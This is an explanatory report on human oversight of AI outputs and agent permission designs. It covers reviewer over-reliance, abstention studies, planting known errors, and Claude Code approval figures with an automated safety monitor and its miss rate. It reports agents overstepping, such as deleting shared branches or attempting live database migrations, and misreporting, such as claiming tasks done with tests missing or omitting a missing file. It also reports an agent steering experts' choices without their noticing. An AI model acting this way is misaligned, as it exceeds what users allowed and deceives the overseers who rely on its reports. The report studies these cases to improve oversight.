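The lights may have helped without making anyone check more carefully. A physician could ignore a recommendation because three other models had rated it badly, without re-reading the case. This would improve care if the lights were accurate. But if all four models made the same mistake, a green light would appear beside a wrong recommendation and discourage the physician from questioning it. An employer could test whether green lights have this effect by planting a few wrong outputs with green lights beside them.

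### Explanations

Developers often add explanations to an AI's output, hoping that reviewers will spot faulty reasoning. Vicente and Matute describe the research as mixed, with some experiments finding that explanations reduce over-reliance and others finding that they increase it. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

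In the meal experiment, explanations did not protect people from errors. Participants who immediately saw a suggestion with its explanation found the right ingredient in only 8% of the meals the AI got wrong. But every participant who had an AI also had explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse with the suggestion alone.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely study each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a paper on medical chatbots, suggests that well-designed explanations may partly make up for the trust a system loses by being unreliable. That may benefit a company selling the system, but it is a danger for an employer relying on reviewers to catch the system's errors.

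Reasons are probably more useful when reviewers can check them quickly. If a recruitment tool rejects a candidate and gives the reason "no driving licence listed in the CV", a recruiter can check this in a few seconds, and a mistake will be obvious. If the reason is "limited evidence of leadership potential", the recruiter would have to assess the whole application to find out whether it was true. A persuasive paragraph of this type may make the rejection seem well considered without making it easier to check.

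### When the AI declines to answer

An AI system can also signal doubt by withholding its answer, which researchers call abstention. A withheld answer can't mislead the reviewer, but the reviewer must then handle the case alone, and may come to trust the system's remaining answers more or less than before.

In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 108 people who judged whether phrases from shoppers' descriptions were about a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear, and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A simulated system was always right about the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, it gave some people the right answer, some the wrong answer and some no answer.

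| System's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | People's accuracy on them |
|---|---:|
| Right suggestion | 76% |
| No suggestion | 69% |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% |

Wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy by 27 points, while right ones raised it by only 7, a gain that could be due to chance. If people responded the same way to a system that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, its suggestions on ambiguous phrases would improve their accuracy only if more than about 79% of them were right. Below that, people would be more accurate without suggestions. Over half of the people who received wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them.

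Participants rated the abstaining system about as competent and trustworthy as the others. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that a system can abstain without losing credibility. But the study had only 108 people in three groups, so it could have missed a modest loss of trust. It also didn't test whether people accepted more of the answers the system did give.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) tested this directly in an experiment. 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, answering each question before they saw the AI's response. One group received advice every time. The other group had learned that the AI would give advice only when it judged that its advice would help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the earlier questions. Both groups received advice on the last two questions.

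| Accepted the advice on the last two questions | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing patience. Before the AI first abstained, experts in both groups accepted its advice about equally often when their own answer had been wrong. Acceptance later fell to 41% among experts who received advice every time, but was 67% among those who saw abstentions. The experts who saw abstentions also found the task less mentally demanding, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 percentage points of the difference. Abstention did not significantly raise their confidence in the AI. The small fall in acceptance among participants who did not rate themselves as experts could be due to chance.

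Wolczynski and colleagues show that abstention made experts more receptive, which is encouraging for an employer whose experts ignore good advice. But the advice in this experiment was always correct, so the study could not test whether abstention made experts better at rejecting errors. The AI also abstained on randomly chosen questions, whereas a real system would abstain when it was unsure.

If abstaining makes reviewers more receptive to the answers an AI does give, that could cancel out some of its benefit. Suppose an AI that would be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases declines to answer 150 of them, including 40 that it would have got wrong. The remaining 850 answers contain 60 errors. A reviewer who misses 55% of errors would have let through 55 if the AI had answered every case, and now lets through 33. But if the reviewer assumes that the AI answers only when it is right, and so misses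 90% of errors, 54 get through. The reviewer will also make some mistakes on the 150 cases the AI left to them.

### Planting known errors

As with the fake cheating alerts, an employer can test any of these designs on its own staff by planting known errors among the real outputs. The share of planted errors that reviewers fail to correct is the undercorrection rate under ordinary working conditions.

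An employer can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors got through. The invented reviewer from the earlier example overrode 45 real errors and missed 55. Suppose the employer has checked the overrides, so it knows about the 45 but not the 55. It plants 40 errors, and the reviewer catches 18, or 45%. If the reviewer catches real errors at the same rate, the 45 are 45% of the total, so there were about 100 real errors and the reviewer missed about 55.

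The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are too obvious and the reviewer catches 32 of the 40, the same calculation gives about 56 real errors, with only 11 missed. An employer can make the planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes that the system made and somebody found later.

The employer also needs to plant enough errors to measure detection rates reliably. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the reviewer catches 140 of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. Planting 20 errors among 1,000 real outputs adds about 2% to the work, but at that rate a reliable score for one person may take months. Combined results for a whole team become useful much sooner.

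If the employer counts only how many planted errors a reviewer catches, a reviewer can score perfectly by rejecting everything. The employer should also include outputs it knows to be right and count how many of those the reviewer overrides. It must also ensure that no planted error can do harm. Duolingo used exams it had already scored, and a hospital could use old scans, but adding a false finding to a current patient's record would be dangerous.

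Secret tests may also damage staff's trust in their managers. Belzak and colleagues measured the proctors' decisions but not how they felt about the tests, so their experiment doesn't show how serious this risk is. Reviewers who discover a planted error may start to wonder whether each strange output is a trick, and stop reporting real faults because they assume someone planted them. If managers use the results for discipline, reviewers may also override good outputs to be safe.

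Airport security uses a more open version of the method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Screeners know this happens, and they see a message afterwards saying that the weapon was not real. An employer could do the same by announcing that it plants errors, revealing each one soon after the decision, and using the results to improve the interface or the workload. Staff who know about the tests may check more carefully, so the results would be a poor guide to how they worked before. If the tests continue, though, the extra care may be the tests' main benefit.

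### The designs compared

The figures below come from different tasks and groups of people, so readers can't rank the designs by effect size. None of the figures for extra time is a measured average.

| Design | Effect on missed errors | Effect on wrongly rejected outputs | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-first, heart sounds | No overall improvement; 48% missed in the last block, compared with 35% for AI-first | Not separately reported | A second decision on every case |
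| Three forcing designs combined, meals | Choice of the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48% | Probably a small increase | An extra decision, a click or a 30-second wait |
| Evidence rule, exam alerts | Fake alerts upheld fell from 50% to 29% | Genuine alerts rejected rose from 9% to 13%, perhaps partly correctly | Possibly a closer look at the video |
| General warning, tissue samples | Fell from about 30% to 17% in one experiment; no clear change in another | No clear increase | Seconds, once |
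| Accuracy figure and traffic lights, diagnosis | Unknown; overall scores rose by 7.6 points | Unknown | Seconds per case, plus running three more models |
| Explanations | Mixed | Mixed | Reading time on every case |
| AI abstention, ambiguous phrases | Avoids the 27-point loss from a wrong suggestion | No output to reject, but loses the possible 7-point gain from a right one | The reviewer decides those cases alone |
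| Planted errors | Measures them; may reduce them if staff know | Measures them if the employer also plants right outputs | About 2% more work for 20 planted among 1,000 |

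## What does approval mean when an AI agent asks permission to act?

A radiologist or an exam proctor reviews one output at a time, and usually nothing happens until they decide. An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Some of these are hard to undo, so its developer has to decide when the agent must stop and ask. The best evidence comes from coding agents, largely because Anthropic has published figures on how people use its agent, Claude Code.

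### What each kind of "yes" covers

| Form of approval | What the user sees | What a "yes" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a single action | One command or file edit, before it happens | That action |
| Plan approval | A list of intended steps | The general approach, but few of the details |
| Review of a finished change | All the edited lines, afterwards | Every choice the agent made on the way |
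| Standing permission | A rule for a type of action | Every later action that fits the rule |

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and every command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, nobody could start a large task and walk away. Anthropic later added plan approval because people sometimes stopped paying attention to repeated prompts. The agent describes its plan, and the user can edit it before the agent starts and still intervene while it works.

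Standing permissions, which let an agent act without asking each time, can be narrow or almost unlimited. A narrow one might let the agent read a calendar but not send invitations. Permission to run any Python program is almost unlimited, though it may sound just as specific, because such a program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission if the agent can't make progress, for example after three blocked actions in a row.

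People and AI systems can easily read too much into a "yes". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. When Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the check let 17% through. In most of the misses the developers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to, for instance because they had approved something similar earlier. A manager who reads the log later can also wrongly conclude that the user consented.

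### One huge change or a stream of prompts

Ortmann Lee describes two ways a coding agent can lead a developer to approve work without properly reviewing it. In one, the agent works alone and returns a single change spread across many files. The developer can't take it all in but approves it anyway, perhaps looks at it properly later, and then has to fix whatever is wrong. In the other, the agent asks about every file or function, and the developer keeps clicking "yes".

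When the agent submits its work as one huge change, the developer sees it too late. If the agent chose the wrong way to store dates in its first ten minutes, everything it wrote afterwards may depend on that choice, so objecting means discarding hours of work. A prompt before each command comes early enough, but the developer often can't tell much from a single command about why the agent is asking to run it. The logs are also misleading. They show only one confirmation for the hundreds of choices in a huge change, and the hundreds of confirmations from a stream of prompts look like close supervision.

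As a better model, Ortmann Lee proposes a good junior colleague, who neither disappears for a day nor asks about every detail. Such a colleague writes a plan, points out assumptions while they are still easy to correct, and divides the work into parts that somebody can review. This is an argument by analogy, but a small study gives it some support. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they finished less of the test.

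Plan approval also fits how people already divide work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average. Someone who approves a plan therefore leaves most decisions about how to carry it out to the agent, including some that may matter a great deal, such as which database a command will change.

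### What approval rates leave out

All but the first of these figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which makes the company's case for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---:|
| Prompts approved, around March 2026 | 93% |
| Prompts approved, August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans rejected | 39% |
| Users who had written a standing rule for commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
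| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
| Sessions that started with prompts switched off | 25% |

Many of the standing rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow something practically equivalent, such as any Python program. Nearly half of all users had therefore let the agent do practically anything if these are shares of all users, or about a quarter if they are shares of the users with a rule.

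Developers could read every request and still approve 97% of them, because most commands are routine. The rate also leaves out everyone who has switched the prompts off, and they may be the people least inclined to check.

Users rejected plans 13 times as often as prompts, which suggests that they give plans more thought. But a user may reject a sound plan because they have had a better idea, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users caught errors. These figures also exclude interruptions. If a user approves a plan and stops the agent ten minutes later, they have overridden it, but a count of clicks would include only the approval.

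To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
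|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habituation, though people whose sessions ran that long may also have differed from the others.

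The testers were not protecting their own files, so a developer whose own files were at risk might do better. The catch rate also does not measure false alarms. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

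Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. But its own test suggests that few people check carefully when they just get another prompt. Developers of agents will have to find a better way to ask for a person's judgement on the changes that most need it.

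### When no option is wrong

An agent can also influence choices that have no right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert makes the important decisions while the agent writes the code and does the calculations. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had.

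Each participant spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend whether to extend or end the programme. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
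| How to compare farms | By their results, adjusted for other differences | By how much their results changed |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By production | Every farm equally |

Experts could defend either option in each row. For example, yield per hectare makes sense if the cooperative is short of land, and yield per unit of cost if it is short of money.

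Participants didn't know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position. Even participants who already had a view switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them.

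The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. A fifth coin flip decided which recommendation the agent would favour, and this moved participants' choices by 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues also found that the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mainly through the analysis, for example by persuading someone to use a measure that makes the programme look poor, rather than by arguing for ending the programme.

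Afterwards, participants could mostly recall what they had decided, and 52% felt that the recommendation belonged more to them than to the agent. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

If the cooperative had asked each analyst to approve and justify every choice, the record would have contained four sensible decisions with four sensible reasons. A second expert would have found no mistakes, and the undercorrection rate would have been meaningless because no output was wrong. The analysts would probably have left any box for recording doubt empty, since they did not suspect that anything was wrong. The researchers could detect the influence only because they had flipped the coins.

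Following the agent may do little harm in a single analysis, particularly if the analyst had no preference, but it matters more when many analysts use the same agent. KIberblick reports that the agent, when not assigned a side, picked the same five options in 91% of runs. A cooperative that hired ten analysts for their independent opinions might therefore get the same model's usual choices from all of them.

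Ordinary agents may argue less persistently than one instructed to take a side. The participants were also new to farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis, so people who know their subject well might resist more. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view first. Turner proposes that the agent point out each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. The trial tested none of these remedies. If analysts noted their own preference before the agent gave its view, there would at least be a record of any later change of mind.

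### Obstacles missing from the agent's report

Sometimes the agent has come across a reason for doubt that the person hasn't seen. If the agent leaves it out of its report, the person may approve the work without knowing there was anything to question.

Suppose a manager asks an agent for the total of last year's refunds, and the file for March is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 months and reports the sum as the total. The manager checks the addition, finds it correct and approves a figure that is too low. Reading the report more carefully would not have helped, because it doesn't mention the missing file.

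Hinshelwood (2026), in *AI Agents Lie About Being Done*, describes an agent that reported every task complete when half the tests were missing. This is one practitioner's anecdote and doesn't show how common the problem is, but the explanation, that only the agent was asked whether the work was done, is plausible. Hinshelwood recommends checking completion against something observable. In the refund example, ordinary software could count the monthly files and stop if it found only 11. Telling an agent to report obstacles is easier, but the reviewer still depends on the agent's account of its own work.

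### One database change, approved in two ways

Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a case in which an agent attempted "migrations" (changes to how a database is organised) on a live database. An invented example shows how little a single approval of such a change can mean.

An online shop has 200,000 customers and stores their telephone numbers in two columns, an old one called "phone" and a newer one called "mobile". A developer asks an agent to merge them. The agent writes a script and asks, "Run the migration to merge the phone columns?" The developer clicks "yes", and the script does three things:

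1. It copies the old number across wherever "mobile" is empty.
2. Where the columns contain different numbers, it keeps the one in "mobile".
3. It deletes the "phone" column.

The log shows that the developer approved the migration, but they were thinking only of the merger they had asked for and didn't know that 6,000 customers had two different numbers. If the old column held the current numbers for some of those customers, the shop can now recover them only from a backup.

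A redesigned approval form requires the agent to list its assumptions, the irreversible steps and the questions it couldn't settle. The user answers each one separately, and no answer is preselected.

| Item | Type | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The script will change the live database | Assumption | Yes, that's right |
| Where the numbers differ, "mobile" is current (6,000 customers) | Assumption | Not sure, run it on a copy first |
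| Delete the "phone" column | Irreversible step | Not yet |
| Does any other program still use "phone"? | Open question | Not sure, ask the billing team |

Answering "Not sure" now makes the software block the live migration, run the script on a copy and list the 6,000 conflicts. The developer compares 100 of them with recent delivery records and finds that the old column has the current number in 30. If the sample is typical, the original script would have discarded about 1,800 current numbers. The developer changes the rule to keep whichever number the customer updated last. Meanwhile, the billing team replies that its invoicing program still reads from "phone", so the deletion has to wait.

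The new record contains a confirmation, a doubt, a postponed step and a referral, along with what the developer learned from each. If customers later complain about wrong numbers, the shop can see which assumption to re-examine.

Nobody could have answered the billing question from the trial run, because the invoicing program doesn't use the copy. That is why the form needs more than one kind of "not sure". The copy also contains customers' personal data, so the shop has to protect it as carefully as the original.

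Asking four questions before every action would bring back the stream of prompts. The shop could use the longer form only for steps that are hard to reverse, and let the agent make routine code edits without asking, since developers can restore an earlier version.

The form also depends on the agent to list the right items. If the agent had left out the 6,000 conflicts, the developer would have seen a shorter form and probably approved it. Ordinary software can fill some of these gaps, for example by detecting that a script deletes a column or connects to the live database. It would have more trouble recognising that "mobile is current" was a guess, so somebody who knows the data still needs to read the script.
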